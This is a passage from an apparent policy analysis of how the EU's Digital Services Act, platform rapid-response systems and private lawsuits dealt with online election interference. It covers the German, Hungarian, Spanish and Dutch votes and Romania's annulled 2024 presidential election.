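The Commission does not seem to have used either article during an election. The reasons may be political as well as legal, because a public order to a platform in the last weeks of a campaign would let the losing side say that Brussels had intervened. Orbán's supporters said this in Hungary in 2026, apparently without any such order.

### Who did what before the German vote of 2025

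Most of the official activity described in Alvarado Rincón's review took place in the last five weeks before the German vote:

- 17 January: the Commission took the steps against X described earlier.
- 22 January: the interior minister, Nancy Faeser, met the large platforms to discuss disinformation and hate crime.
- 24 January: the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which is Germany's Digital Services Coordinator, held a round table with Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft, Snapchat, TikTok and X, together with national authorities and civil society groups.
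- 30 January: twelve member states urged the Commission to use its DSA powers against interference in elections.
- 31 January: the agency and the Commission ran a stress test with the same platforms.
- 19 February: the Board adopted its election toolkit for coordinators, four days before Germany voted.

In a stress test, officials present invented incidents and the companies explain how they would respond. The German scenarios included deepfakes, networks of fake accounts, incitement to violence and harassment meant to silence people. Such a test can reveal that nobody at a company answers the emergency number, but not whether the company will act against a real operation that brings it advertising revenue. A company that performs badly faces no penalty.

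Alongside the coordinator, Germany's domestic intelligence service set up a task force on foreign influence, the interior ministry opened a central office to detect foreign information manipulation, and the Federal Returning Officer, who runs the election, published corrections of false claims about the vote. Some politicians and campaigners argued that Musk's support for the AfD on X might be an illegal foreign donation, since German law treats advertising by third parties as a donation to the party. It remained uncertain how that rule applies to a platform owner's own posts.

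Voluntary cooperation also had limits. When the Bundestag's digital committee invited X, Meta and TikTok to discuss the election, they declined because of the short notice. Alvarado Rincón also found that the coordinator had focused on very large platforms, although Telegram and other smaller services carry much political content and do not participate in the codes of conduct. A coordinator's emergency contacts matter more for those services.

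In a radio interview in January, Klaus Müller, the agency's president, said that the DSA gives authorities no means of acting in advance, and that they can only review what has happened and, if necessary, impose penalties. He called this a fundamental dilemma in a constitutional democracy. Two months earlier, his Romanian counterpart had taken a very different view and called for the suspension of TikTok. The two officials had the same role under the same regulation, so a platform could hardly predict from the law alone what a coordinator would ask of it.

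### Early preparation in Hungary, a late round table in Spain

Hungary's coordinator, the National Media and Infocommunications Authority (NMHH), had more time. It began preparing in the third quarter of 2025 for a regular election due in spring 2026. According to NMHH's *Report by the Digital Services Coordinator in Hungary* (2026), its staff met Meta, TikTok, Google, X and Microsoft between November and February. They set up and tested emergency channels to the companies, then brought the companies together with the courts and electoral bodies on 5 March, 38 days before the vote. From two weeks before election day, they watched for reports outside office hours.

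The coordinator, the NMHH, received no incident reports, while Political Capital reported 1,739 items to Meta alone over much the same period. The lack of reports to the coordinator is therefore weak evidence that the campaign was clean. People with something to report went to the platforms or the electoral commissions, and the NMHH thinks it contributed to this by publicly explaining how few powers it had.

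Before the official campaign began, the Budapest branch of Fidesz published an AI-generated video in which a girl waits for her father while he is executed at the front. It warned that Brussels was preparing to make this nightmare real. Citizens emailed the NMHH, Hungary's media regulator, and the chairman of another party wrote it several open letters. The NMHH answered that it could neither judge the content nor order its removal, and that Meta is established in Ireland. Many people had already reported the video to Facebook, which left it online. The NMHH could have passed a formal complaint under the Digital Services Act on to the Irish coordinator, but nobody submitted one.

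Hungary's National Election Commission can rule that a post breaks electoral law, but the country's media authority, the NMHH, thinks it may be worth examining whether the commission can order the platform to take the post down.

Spain's regulator started later because the election was called early. On 4 November 2026, 25 days before the vote, Europa Press' *Google, Meta, TikTok o X exponen ante CNMC medidas* (2026) ("Google, Meta, TikTok or X present measures to the CNMC") reported that the competition and markets authority, the CNMC, had hosted a round table where Google, Meta, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, Wikimedia and X described their measures against systemic risks. Spain had not properly empowered the CNMC as coordinator, but it needed no powers to hold a round table. By then the Russian videos described earlier had been circulating for weeks, and the meeting gave nobody a way to make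 Meta act on the 205 pages that Maldita.es reported.

### How the rapid response system works

The rapid response system belongs to the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, a set of commitments by platforms, advertising firms, fact-checkers and civil society groups. Companies join voluntarily, and X is not a member. But since 2025 the Commission has treated the code as a recognised way for very large services to reduce risks under the DSA. Auditors check whether members keep their commitments, and the Commission may hold an unexplained refusal to join against a company. Before this change took effect, the platforms cut their commitments under the code by 31%, and those supporting fact-checkers by 64%, according to Alvarado Rincón.

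According to the Code of Conduct on Disinformation's *Elections* page, the code's rapid response system opens automatically four weeks before a vote and closes one week after it. A fact-checker who finds a suspicious post, account or trend should first report it through the platform's ordinary reporting tool, then flag it through the system. The platform decides what to do under its own terms of service, not the voting country's electoral law, and has not promised any particular action. Public authorities cannot flag anything, and the Commission provides only logistical support.

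In Hungary the system opened on 16 March 2026, 27 days before the vote. Political Capital and Lakmusz took part as members of the Hungarian branch of the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-wide network of fact-checkers and researchers. The national coordinator did not take part, and the participants share no information with it about their work.

*The Enforcement Gap* (Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues, 2026) records how platforms responded to the two organisations' reports. Meta removed 73% of the 1,739 items that Political Capital reported, though only 61% of the advertisements among them, and 77% of the 86 links that Lakmusz reported. It usually answered within a day, and within one or two hours on election day. Google received reports of 15 advertisements for a government petition, nearly identical to ones that Meta had removed. It removed none and sent no written reply.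 TikTok found no violation in a network of 105 accounts that researchers believed were coordinated, and gave no reasons. The researchers began monitoring on 20 February, so some of these reports may predate the opening of the system.

Despite Meta's seemingly respectable removal rate, a single advertiser could keep its videos in circulation for weeks. The Facebook page *Kutyakalandok* ("Dog Adventures"), one of the pages that falsely posed as supporters of a small opposition party, ran 121 advertisements for five AI-generated videos, with at least one running every day from 20 February to 10 April. When an advertisement ended, the page launched another for the same video that day or the next in 96% of cases. At the peak, it ran 17 advertisements for one video at once, so removing one had little effect.

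By 28 February, Meta had removed ten advertisements for another video, about a soldier's widow, from the page *Nem a mi háborúnk*. The video reappeared that same day on a page created the day before, where one advertisement ran for almost four weeks and reached 76,831 accounts. This was similar in size to the electorate of the constituency it targeted, which has about 76,000 registered voters, although reach counts accounts rather than voters and some of those accounts may have belonged to people outside the constituency. The system let researchers report items quickly but did nothing to make Meta connect related items.

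### Was Hungary the first?

Jerzy Kwaśniewski, president of the conservative Polish legal institute Ordo Iuris, co-led a mission that observed the Hungarian vote. In *Hungary’s election was clean. The campaign was not* (Brussels Signal, 2026), he wrote that the Commission had turned the DSA into a tool of electoral censorship by activating the rapid response system for the first time and appointing 44 left-leaning fact-checkers.

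The signatories of the Code of Practice on Disinformation piloted its rapid response system at the European elections of June 2024. Democracy Reporting International sent the first notification, about TikTok accounts of unclear origin that promoted politicians and parties. EDMO counted 18 notifications before that vote. The platforms answered all of them and, in 12 cases, removed or banned at least some of the content or accounts. According to the Code's *Romania Elections 2024* page, the signatories activated the system again for that country's elections.

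Kwaśniewski also misdescribes the 44, which include platforms such as Meta and TikTok. According to the Irish news site Gript, a Commission spokesman said that they were the signatories of the system and had decided to activate it themselves. The confusion over who is in charge is understandable, because Voltsichina and colleagues also write that the Commission activates and coordinates the system, though two of their organisations used it.

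His account of the effects is harder to check. He reports that Facebook notified Orbán, the foreign minister and Fidesz accounts that it had demoted their posts. That may be true, but he does not show that a flag in the system caused the demotions. His evidence that Facebook boosted Péter Magyar, the leader of Tisza, is that Magyar's posts drew far more reactions per follower than those of better-known leaders. A politician about to win a two-thirds majority might well get such reactions without help. Google's and TikTok's replies also show that the platforms did not simply obey. According to TikTok's own disclosures for March 2026, which the NMHH summarises, TikTok removed one fake network that attacked Tisza and another that attacked Fidesz.

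The accusation nevertheless spread to the United States, where the chair of the House Judiciary Committee told the Commission in a letter the day before the vote that the system served to censor pro-Orbán voices. EDMO's *Orbán has been defeated, but what comes next* replied that the platforms always make the decisions.

That is correct, but it does not answer a fair complaint about secrecy. The system's meetings are closed, and the participants publish their reports only afterwards. A month after the Hungarian vote, the NMHH still could not find a report that covered it. Until such reports appear, outsiders cannot check whose posts the fact-checkers flagged. The European Conservative's *Brussels’ Rapid Response System* questioned the system's impartiality based on who takes part in it day to day. A public list of flags and their outcomes would answer such doubts better than a denial.

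### Speed and lawful speech

Haste raises the risk of mistakes, which are hard to undo before an election. A moderator with an hour to judge a post has reason to remove it, because a fake left online may become a scandal, while few people will notice if a lawful post disappears. The candidate who wrote the post can complain, but if it is restored after the vote, that is too late to help her campaign. Kwaśniewski gives the example of László Toroczkai, leader of the far-right party Mi Hazánk, who he says could not get back into his Facebook account in the last weeks of the campaign despite a court ruling in his favour.

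Supporters of the system share part of this concern. EDMO thought the high share of removals in 2024 was a problem. It prefers labels and context, and would reserve removal for exceptional cases such as illegal conduct or imminent harm, because removing content without explanation invites accusations of censorship and makes martyrs of those who spread falsehoods. Alvarado Rincón warns that some governments could use the power to order removals as a pretext for silencing opponents.

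The usual reply is that most of the work can be done early, when nobody has to judge a post in an hour. The Commission's guidelines already recommend starting up to six months ahead, and the Hungarian coordinator showed that authorities can keep to such a schedule. The reply is convincing for paid advertising. Meta had already decided that the widow video was prohibited political advertising when the new page launched it again. The company could have stopped it with software that recognised a file removed the day before, without making a new judgment about speech under time pressure. It could have built that software months earlier.

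Early elections weaken the reply. Nobody in Berlin or Madrid had six months' notice, so a company can be ready for a snap election only if it is always ready. Temporary measures then become permanent, as Peukert feared. Permanent checks on who pays for advertisements restrict nobody's opinions, and the Commission now wants Meta to introduce them against scams. But a permanent policy of showing people less political content would limit the reach of political opinions.

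Preparation also cannot settle how to handle a fake that appears on the eve of the vote. EDMO pointed out that no major incident occurred in the last days before the 2024 European elections, so the system's performance then does not show how it would handle one. Someone still has to decide within hours whether a recording is genuine, but early planning can at least ensure that a person who speaks the language is on duty. In Hungary, Political Capital recorded no weekend activity by Meta except on election day, a Sunday.

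## Lawsuits against platforms before election day

Anyone who finds the regulators too slow can try suing the platform. Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin election monitor, sued X for data about the German and Hungarian elections. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta over the design of its feeds before the Dutch election. Courts issued orders against the companies before all three votes. By election day, X had not complied with the German order and Meta had not complied with the Dutch one. It is unclear whether X had complied with the Hungarian order by then.

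### How a private party can enforce the DSA

An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, so a judge in Berlin or Amsterdam can apply the DSA much like a national statute. The Commission's exclusive powers over very large services concern public enforcement, meaning investigations and fines. Article 54 lets users claim compensation for harm caused by a breach of the DSA, but it does not mention court orders requiring a platform to do something or to stop. Berlin Regional Court II nevertheless inferred from Article 54, in its *Ruling on Case No. 41 O 140/25 ev* (2025), that the DSA allows private suits and that German law can provide such orders.

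Claimants still have to show that the provision they rely on gives them a right of their own, and they need a court with jurisdiction. Under the Brussels I Regulation, the EU's rules on which country's courts hear a civil case, they must normally sue a company where it is based, which for X and Meta means Ireland. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) write in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* that few research projects can afford Irish litigation because it is expensive and losing there is risky. All three work for organisations that brought the Berlin cases, but the point about cost is hard to dispute. For a tort, a civil wrong that does not arise from a contract, Article 7(2) of the regulation also allows claimants to sue where the harm occurs.

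Because a full trial would end long after the vote, claimants ask for an urgent injunction, a provisional order that a judge can make within days on plausible evidence. In Germany they must show that they probably have the right they claim and that they cannot wait for a trial. If they knew the facts and waited more than a month or two to apply, the court may conclude that the matter was not urgent to them. The test is stricter when the order would give them everything they could win at trial, as an order to hand over data does. According to the Berlin Court of Appeal (2026), such an order is possible if waiting for a trial would effectively deny them justice.

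### DRI's suit over the German election

Article 40(12) of the DSA requires very large services to give researchers prompt access to data that anyone can see on the service, such as the text of posts and the number of likes and shares. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data and study systemic risks. The company decides on each application itself. Collecting such data by hand is slow, and GFF's *X Prevents Research on Potential Election Interference* points out that users or the platform can delete posts at any time, so access after the vote is worth less. (GFF, the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, is a German association that brings test cases on civil rights and supported DRI's suits.)

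In earlier monitoring across five elections in 2024 and 2025, Democracy Reporting International (DRI) identified 735 TikTok accounts that impersonated parties or candidates, according to its *Access or Exit Democracy?* (2025). TikTok removed 78.9% of them after DRI reported them.

DRI and an individual researcher first asked X for data on 17 April 2024. X asked for more information twice, said in July that it would review the application, and then stopped responding. In November the applicants asked whether X had rejected their application, and X confirmed on 28 November that it had. They applied again on 22 January 2025, this time only for data on the federal election of 23 February, and sued on 4 February.

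Two days later a single judge, without hearing X, ordered immediate and unrestricted access until 25 February. X did not comply, and GFF and DRI asked the court for a penalty payment. X objected to the order on 13 February. It also challenged several judges for bias, and succeeded against the judge who had made the order because he had spent three months of his legal training at GFF. The vote took place and the order's access period ended. DRI never received any data, heise online's *Data access for researchers* reported.

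After a hearing on 13 May 2025, three other judges revoked the order. They accepted that the court had jurisdiction, because DRI had its seat in Berlin and ran the project there, so the harm from a refusal would occur there. But they found that DRI had waited too long. It had known the likely election date since mid-November and had known of the refusal since 28 November, and its January application only narrowed its earlier one. The claimants had to pay the costs.

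The judges did not decide whether DRI met the conditions of Article 40(12), so the ruling was a smaller victory for researchers than DRI's own report suggests. The two months DRI spent before going to court, partly on a second application to X, counted against it.

### DRI's suit over the Hungarian election

DRI applied to X again on 5 November 2025 for data covering 1 January to 30 June 2026, so it could look for coordinated fake accounts and foreign manipulation around Hungary's vote of 12 April. X refused on 12 December, a week after the Commission fined it €120 million. According to Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, the Commission imposed the fine in part because X accepted only 4.7% of researchers' requests.

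This time DRI sued within five days. A different judge at the same Berlin Regional Court II dismissed the application on 23 December, ruling that German courts had no jurisdiction. DRI appealed on 29 December. On 17 February 2026, 54 days before the vote, the Berlin Court of Appeal overturned the dismissal and ordered X to provide access until 30 June with no limit on volume.

The appeal court held that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right they can enforce themselves. X had argued that only individuals could be researchers and that DRI was an activist organisation with political aims. The court replied that the DSA contains no such limit and that a civil society group may have political aims and still do research. X also argued that DRI had caused the urgency itself, since the election date had long been foreseeable. But DRI had to disclose its funding in the application and had secured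 it only shortly before. In the court's view, researchers can expect a prompt answer and need to apply only a few weeks before they want the data.

The order did not include the threat of a fine that DRI had requested. German law does not allow a court to threaten a penalty in advance when only the defendant can perform the act, so DRI would have had to return to court if X did nothing. It is unclear whether X delivered the data before Hungary voted. Alvarado Rincón and her co-authors, writing seventeen days after the ruling, did not mention any delivery. Hausfeld, the law firm that represented DRI, does not mention one either in *Data access under the DSA*.

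Some Hungarians saw the case as another kind of foreign interference. Pilkington (2026), in *Foreign Interference in EU Elections*, a study from the Hungarian Institute of International Affairs, called the different outcomes of the two Berlin suits notable and raised the question of double standards where groups that oppose foreign influence have themselves received foreign money. The outcomes differed because DRI waited 68 days after the refusal in the German case and five in the Hungarian one. The concern about money is stronger. Of the €6.7 million that DRI reported as income for 2023, €3.2 million came from the German foreign ministry and €1.8 million from the EU, according to heise online. A German court ordered an Irish company to give data about a Hungarian election to a group partly funded by the German state, and no Hungarian authority was involved. Still, the order covered only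 posts and figures that any Hungarian could already see on X.

Researchers may soon be able to use Article 40(12) against a chatbot company. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026. The designation settles the argument over whether ChatGPT can count as one. But Article 40(12) covers only publicly accessible data, and conversations with a chatbot are private, so researchers could not use it to find out what ChatGPT tells voters.

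### Bits of Freedom's suit over Facebook and Instagram

Profiling here means using data about a user to predict what she will want to see. Article 38 requires very large services to offer at least one version of each recommender system that works without profiling. In practice this is usually a chronological feed. Under Article 27(3), users must be able to easily choose and change their preferred version in the part of the service where the ranking happens.

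Meta offered such a feed but made it hard to find. The apps also returned users to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app or moved to another section. After talks with Meta failed, Bits of Freedom sued in September 2025, ahead of the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), an analysis for the DSA Observatory, the Amsterdam District Court's central argument was that users' control over what they see is part of their freedom to gather information, which a democratic election needs. The court thought that having to repeat the choice would wear users down. It ruled that Meta's design broke Article 27(3) and was contrary to the ban on manipulative design in Article 25.

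On 2 October the court gave Meta two weeks to do two things for its Dutch users:

- keep a user's choice of a feed without profiling when she moves around the service or closes and reopens it;
- make that choice directly and easily accessible on the Facebook home page, in the Reels video sections of both services, and on the Instagram home page in the Android app.

For each day of delay, Meta would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000, up to €5 million.

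Meta argued that any measures should lapse after the election because the matter would no longer be urgent, and also that the changes would take six to twelve months. Fabbri points out that the two arguments together would have left nothing to enforce. Meta also said publicly that the Commission and European regulators, not national courts, should handle the matter. On 28 October, the day before the vote, the Amsterdam appeal court suspended enforcement until 31 December, so the feeds were unchanged when the Dutch voted.

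Meta says it made the changes on 6 January 2026, although about 4% of users would not see them until mid-March. Bits of Freedom (2026) reports that Meta withdrew all its objections on the substance one working day before the appeal hearing. The remaining dispute was mainly about urgency and money. In its judgment of 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) held that a claim to stop an ongoing breach of the DSA is urgent by its nature, before or after an election. It doubled the penalty cap to €10 million because Meta could have reached the old cap in fifty days, and that amount was too low to influence a company of its size. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million.

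Bits of Freedom had complained that the feed without profiling lacked essential functions, but the judges could not issue an order on this because the group had not asked for one. Meta has announced a full trial on the substance, and Bits of Freedom reported in May that the company had also appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court.

Nobody seems to have measured how many Dutch users use the new setting, or whether it changes what they see about politics. A chronological feed would keep a recommender system from pushing a fake video to strangers, but it would not remove the same video when a friend shares it.

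### Speed, reach and cost

| | DRI v X, German election | DRI v X, Hungarian election | Bits of Freedom v Meta, Dutch election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court that made the order | Berlin Regional Court II | Berlin Court of Appeal | Amsterdam District Court |
| Who benefited | DRI and one researcher | DRI | All Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram |
| From suit to order | 2 days | 62 days | About a month at most |
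| From order to vote | 17 days | 54 days | 27 days |
| Effect before the vote | None | Unclear | None |
| Legal costs | Claimants paid | X paid | Meta paid €4,697 for the appeal |

All three orders came far faster than any Commission decision. In the German and Dutch cases, the delays came afterward, as the companies objected, appealed or did not comply. A judge can issue an order in two days, but software changes take longer, and the Amsterdam appeal court accepted that two weeks had been unrealistic for Meta. A group that wants a different feed on election day would have to sue many months earlier. That is possible when the feed's design stays the same between campaigns, but much harder when the group is requesting data about an early election.

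The bill for losing in Berlin was probably an affordable few thousand euros, because German fees depend largely on the value of the case, which the court set at €6,000. In Amsterdam, the court refused the winning group's request for its full costs and awarded it €4,697, made up of €827 in expenses and €3,870 in lawyers' fees. Without GFF's lawyers or foundation money, few researchers could bring such cases for every election.

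### Diverging courts and the Commission's role

Meta's claim that the feed is a matter for the Commission is legally weak, and Fabbri calls it unsound, but it deserves more attention as policy. The DSA harmonises platforms' duties, but national judges can read the same duties differently. The Berlin Regional Court II reached opposite conclusions on its own jurisdiction within eight months. Other German courts usually follow an appeal court but do not have to. Procedures also differ. Dutch law required Bits of Freedom to negotiate with Meta before bringing a collective claim, while DRI lost a case in Berlin because it had not sued soon enough. Facebook also now works differently in the Netherlands from the rest of the EU.

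Article 82(3) of the DSA partly addresses conflicts between national courts and the Commission. A national court may not contradict a Commission decision on the same matter. It should also avoid conflict with a decision that the Commission is preparing, if necessary by pausing its own case. The Hungarian ruling is consistent with this rule, since the Commission had already found X in breach over researchers' access to data. In the Dutch case, the Commission had given no official interpretation of Article 27(3), so the court had little to contradict. If the Commission later accepted a weaker design from Meta, the Dutch order would be in doubt.

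That scheme depends on the courts upholding the Commission's decisions. X and Elon Musk have asked the EU's General Court to annul the December 2025 decision. The US Department of Justice announced in *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) that the American government wants to join the case on their side. If the judges rejected the Commission's reading of Article 40(12), platforms could use the ruling against researchers everywhere in the EU.

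National courts can also ask the Court of Justice how to interpret EU law, and its answer guides all of them. X wanted the Berlin appeal court to do this, but the court refused because the matter was urgent and X could still have the question examined in a full trial. That was reasonable with 54 days left, but it means the cases most useful before an election are the least likely to produce a common answer. The Dutch Supreme Court will not necessarily provide one either, because Meta's remaining objections are procedural.

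Private suits also have a limit that people worried about divergence tend to overlook. The Berlin Regional Court II confined compensation claims to duties that a service owes specifically to its users. Researchers' access to data met that test, and a user's choice of feed probably would too. An individual would find it much harder to enforce the general duty in Article 35 to reduce risks to elections, so a candidate who sued to make a platform prepare better for deepfakes would probably lose.

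## Romania's annulled presidential election of 2024

On 6 December 2024, two days before the run-off, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the country's presidential election, largely because of how one candidate's campaign had spread online. The Court had no power over TikTok, where much of the disputed material appeared. The European Commission did, but it had no authority over the election.

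### From the first round to the annulment

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, had averaged about 5% in the polls, according to the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw (OSW, 2024). On 24 November he won the first round with 22.94%. Elena Lasconi of the liberal party USR came second, and the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, missed the run-off by 2,740 votes.

Romanian law requires election material to carry markings that identify it as campaign advertising. Shortly before the first round, the Central Electoral Bureau, which runs the election, asked TikTok to take down Georgescu videos that lacked them. TikTok has said that it complied. The Supreme Council of National Defence, where the president meets senior ministers and intelligence chiefs, disagreed on 28 November. According to the summary of its press release in the European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania*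 (2025), an unnamed candidate, easily recognised as Georgescu, had received "massive exposure" and preferential treatment on TikTok, where videos of him did not label him as a candidate. The council argued that he therefore escaped the limits TikTok placed on the reach of rivals it recognised as candidates. TikTok denied treating him differently.

The Romanian authorities and the Commission then acted in parallel:

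| Date in 2024 | Romanian authorities | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| 26 November | The broadcasting regulator complains to the Commission about TikTok | |
| 28 November | The defence council reviews the intelligence; the Constitutional Court orders a recount | |
| 29 November | First round table with the platforms | Requests information from TikTok |
| 2 December | The Court confirms the first-round result | |
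| 4 December | The president declassifies the intelligence notes | |
| 5 December | New complaints reach the Court | Orders TikTok to preserve data |
| 6 December | The Court annuls the whole election | Discusses the evidence with all national coordinators |
| 17 December | | Opens formal proceedings against TikTok |

President Klaus Iohannis and the defence council had the intelligence by 28 November but did not publish it before the Court's first ruling, according to Verfassungsblog (2024). On 2 December the judges were therefore publicly deciding on a recount and a losing candidate's complaint. When Iohannis released the notes two days later, the deadline for complaints about the first round had passed, according to the Polish Institute of International Affairs' *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election*. The judges had to act on their own initiative or let the run-off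 go ahead, and Romanians abroad had already begun to vote in it.

The Commission may have seen the evidence before Romanian voters did. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in October 2026 that Romania had sent it classified documents shortly after the first round, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026) ("The European Commission investigates TikTok in the context of the elections in Romania"). He said the Commission had to check the allegations before it could open a case. By 6 December it had also learned of signs that accounts in other member states were targeting Romanians living abroad. No Romanian authority had power over this activity, and a coordinator elsewhere in the EU had little reason to look for it.

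### Whether anyone could have acted earlier

Other states held round tables with the platforms before their votes. Lupu (2026), in *Eșecul prevenției online în 2024* ("The failure of online prevention in 2024"), lists round tables for Slovakia in February, Slovenia in March, Austria in August and Ireland on 13 November. Luxembourg held two. Romania, which also had local, European and parliamentary elections that year, did not hold one until five days after Georgescu won the first round.

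ANCOM, the telecoms regulator that serves as Romania's Digital Services Coordinator, replied correctly that the DSA does not oblige states to request such a meeting. The Commission answered, also correctly, that the coordinators organise round tables at their own discretion because elections are a national competence. Each therefore had a sound legal reason to wait for the other to act. On 26 November, 21 Romanian civil society groups criticised ANCOM, the Commission and TikTok for failing to engage proactively or openly. According to *TikTok and the Romanian elections* (Albert, 2024), the groups also faulted the national authorities for haphazard attempts to restrict online speech that disregarded the DSA.

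A round table is not binding, but TikTok's staff might have learned there which markings Romanian law required, and the electoral bureau might have found a contact to call when the unmarked videos appeared.

### What others confirmed and what remains alleged

The declassified notes came from the interior ministry, the domestic and foreign intelligence services and the special telecommunications service. They alleged manipulation of TikTok, suspicious payments and the involvement of an unnamed foreign "state actor". One passage concerned Bogdan Peșchir, a businessman said to have spent about €1 million promoting Georgescu on TikTok. The notes also reported some 85,000 cyberattacks on the electoral infrastructure, none of them successful. The notes summarised intelligence, and the underlying data stayed secret.

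Researchers outside the government confirmed part of this. The Digital Forensic Research Lab, an American group that investigates online influence, found that Telegram channels had sent campaign material to thousands of "volunteers" with instructions to personalise it before posting, which made the posts harder for automated filters to identify as spam. CheckFirst documented coordinated advertising on Meta's services that targeted Romanians and repeatedly broke Meta's rules. Global Witness, a campaign group, tested TikTok's main feed and found that it showed far more content favourable to Georgescu than to Lasconi. Albert, who reports all three findings, points out that the Global Witness test cannot separate manipulation from the ordinary behaviour of users who liked Georgescu's videos.

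According to Hodea (2026), in *TikTok riscă o amendă de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri* ("TikTok risks a fine of up to 6% of turnover"), TikTok reported in April 2025 that it had removed six covert influence networks aimed at Romanians during 2024. It also reported removing more than 5,500 election-related items since late October for breaking its rules.

| Subject | Reasonably well established | Alleged or unresolved |
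|---|---|---|
| Coordinated accounts | Covert networks existed; Telegram channels organised volunteers | How many votes they moved; whether a state ran them |
| Paid promotion | Influencers took money for political content that TikTok bans | Who paid for each campaign, and whether Georgescu knew |
| Campaign funding | Georgescu declared spending of zero | The true sum and its sources |
| TikTok's ranking | A test feed favoured Georgescu | Whether manipulation or user interest caused this |
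| Foreign state | Cyberattacks took place | That Russia directed the online campaign |

In late December 2024 the Romanian investigative site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, then part of the governing coalition, had paid for one of the influencer campaigns that ended up helping Georgescu. The party said that others had diverted its campaign. If so, a rival Romanian party paid for some of the material that the public had taken for a foreign operation. The rest of the pro-Georgescu campaign remains suspect, but Snoop's report is a good reason to treat the intelligence notes as leads rather than proof.

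### The small part of AI-generated content

Press accounts of the case often mention AI because Romania's Constitutional Court found that one candidate's non-transparent use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence" had disadvantaged the others. Neither the European Court of Human Rights' summary nor the one in *Annulment of the electoral process* (Dobrescu, 2025) gives an example of an AI-generated video, image or voice. A passage translated by Radio Moldova states a general rule that candidates must use AI openly and within electoral law.

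The Court may partly have meant the software that ranks videos, which is also AI in a broad sense. But the documented methods were mostly human: real videos of the candidate, paid influencers, and volunteers who reposted material sent to them. Even a perfectly enforced duty to label deepfakes would have changed little in November 2024. A rule requiring disclosure of who paid, and checks on whether the accounts were genuine, would have mattered much more.

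### The Court's reasoning

The Court relied on Article 146(f) of the constitution, which requires it to ensure that the procedure for electing the president is followed and to confirm the result. It ruled unanimously and gave three main grounds.

The judges found that voters had been misinformed, which impaired their freedom to form an opinion. Georgescu's messages had spread aggressively through platform algorithms without the markings that election law requires. The judges also found that he had gained an unfair advantage over the other candidates. Finally, he had reported a campaign budget of zero to the Permanent Electoral Authority, which audits campaign money, while intelligence notes described a costly campaign.

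The finding on funding seems the firmest, since anyone could compare declared spending of zero with a campaign seen by millions. But the electoral authority could have asked about the mismatch before the first round, without secret intelligence.

The Court annulled the entire election, including the registration of candidates and the first round. It ruled that Iohannis would stay in office until a successor took the oath, although his term was due to end on 21 December.

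### The Venice Commission's standards

A week later, the president of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly asked the Venice Commission for an opinion. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and the Venice Commission is its advisory body of constitutional lawyers. The Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) appeared on 27 January, and the full body endorsed it in March. The rapporteurs declined to judge the Romanian facts or the ruling itself, and instead set out general standards that can be compared with what the Court did.

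A court should annul an election only as a last resort, and only if irregularities may have affected the outcome. The court does not need proof that they did, because that would be too high a standard, but the irregularities must raise "genuine and objective doubts" about the result. Some states have a stricter test, and the rapporteurs list Romania among those whose law appears to require that irregularities more likely than not affected the outcome.

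Georgescu led Ciolacu by about 350,000 votes. He would have missed the run-off without the irregularities only if they accounted for roughly one in six of his votes, or fewer if those voters would otherwise have chosen Ciolacu. That is plausible for a candidate who rose from 5% to 23% within weeks, but nobody has shown it, and a late surge of genuine protest votes would produce the same numbers.

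A court that acts on its own initiative carries the burden of proof itself. Its power to do so should be exceptional and clearly regulated, and the candidates affected must be able to submit evidence and arguments. The Romanian ruling looks weakest on these points. Article 146(f) is very general, and the Court did not mention the election law's detailed article on annulment at a competitor's request. Georgescu complained that he had had no chance to refute the accusations.

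The rapporteurs also said that a decision should name the precise violations and must not rest solely on classified intelligence, which may serve only as context. Iohannis had declassified the notes before the ruling, so the Court formally met this standard, but it is less clear that the Court met its purpose of letting others verify the evidence.

The report separates what candidates say in online campaigns from how they pay for it. Political statements are normally protected speech, and the rapporteurs found it "currently hard to see" how the content of a candidate's messages could justify annulment. Breaches of the rules on funding and transparency can justify it if they are serious enough. Success on social media breaks no rule in itself, so a judge must decide whether support from third parties counts as part of the candidate's campaign. That question is especially important if a rival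 party paid some of the influencers.

Annulment normally covers only the places where the irregularities occurred. Germany's Constitutional Court, for example, follows a principle of minimum interference. A court can limit annulment to one district when officials there mishandle postal votes, but a video feed reaches the whole country, so a judge who finds that it distorted the vote has to annul the whole election or let it stand.

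### No ruling on the merits in Strasbourg

Georgescu applied to the European Court of Human Rights on 16 December 2024. Three judges unanimously declared the application inadmissible in a decision dated 11 February 2025.

The right to free elections in the European Convention on Human Rights covers "the choice of the legislature". The judges found that the Romanian president can send a law back to parliament once but cannot propose or adopt one, so the office is not part of the legislature and the right did not apply. The right to a fair trial did not apply either, because the dispute concerned a political right rather than a civil right or a criminal charge. Georgescu had given no arguments for his complaints about free expression and association.

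The judges did not decide whether the annulment was justified, although their decision is sometimes read as approving it. No EU court could decide that question either. In Romania the annulment ruling was final, and the civil rights group APADOR-CH criticised the lack of any appeal. The group also concluded from the Venice report that the annulment had violated several democratic standards, which goes further than the rapporteurs did.

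### Arguments over the annulment

Both sides in the planned run-off between Lasconi and Georgescu criticised the ruling. Lasconi accused the Court of "trampling on democracy", and Georgescu's side called it a judicial coup. Gabriel Elefteriu, a defence analyst, told Brussels Signal (2025) that the documents contained no concrete evidence of Russian interference and no credible link between Georgescu and Russia. OSW, which is not sympathetic to Moscow, thought the evidence vague and the procedure doubtful.

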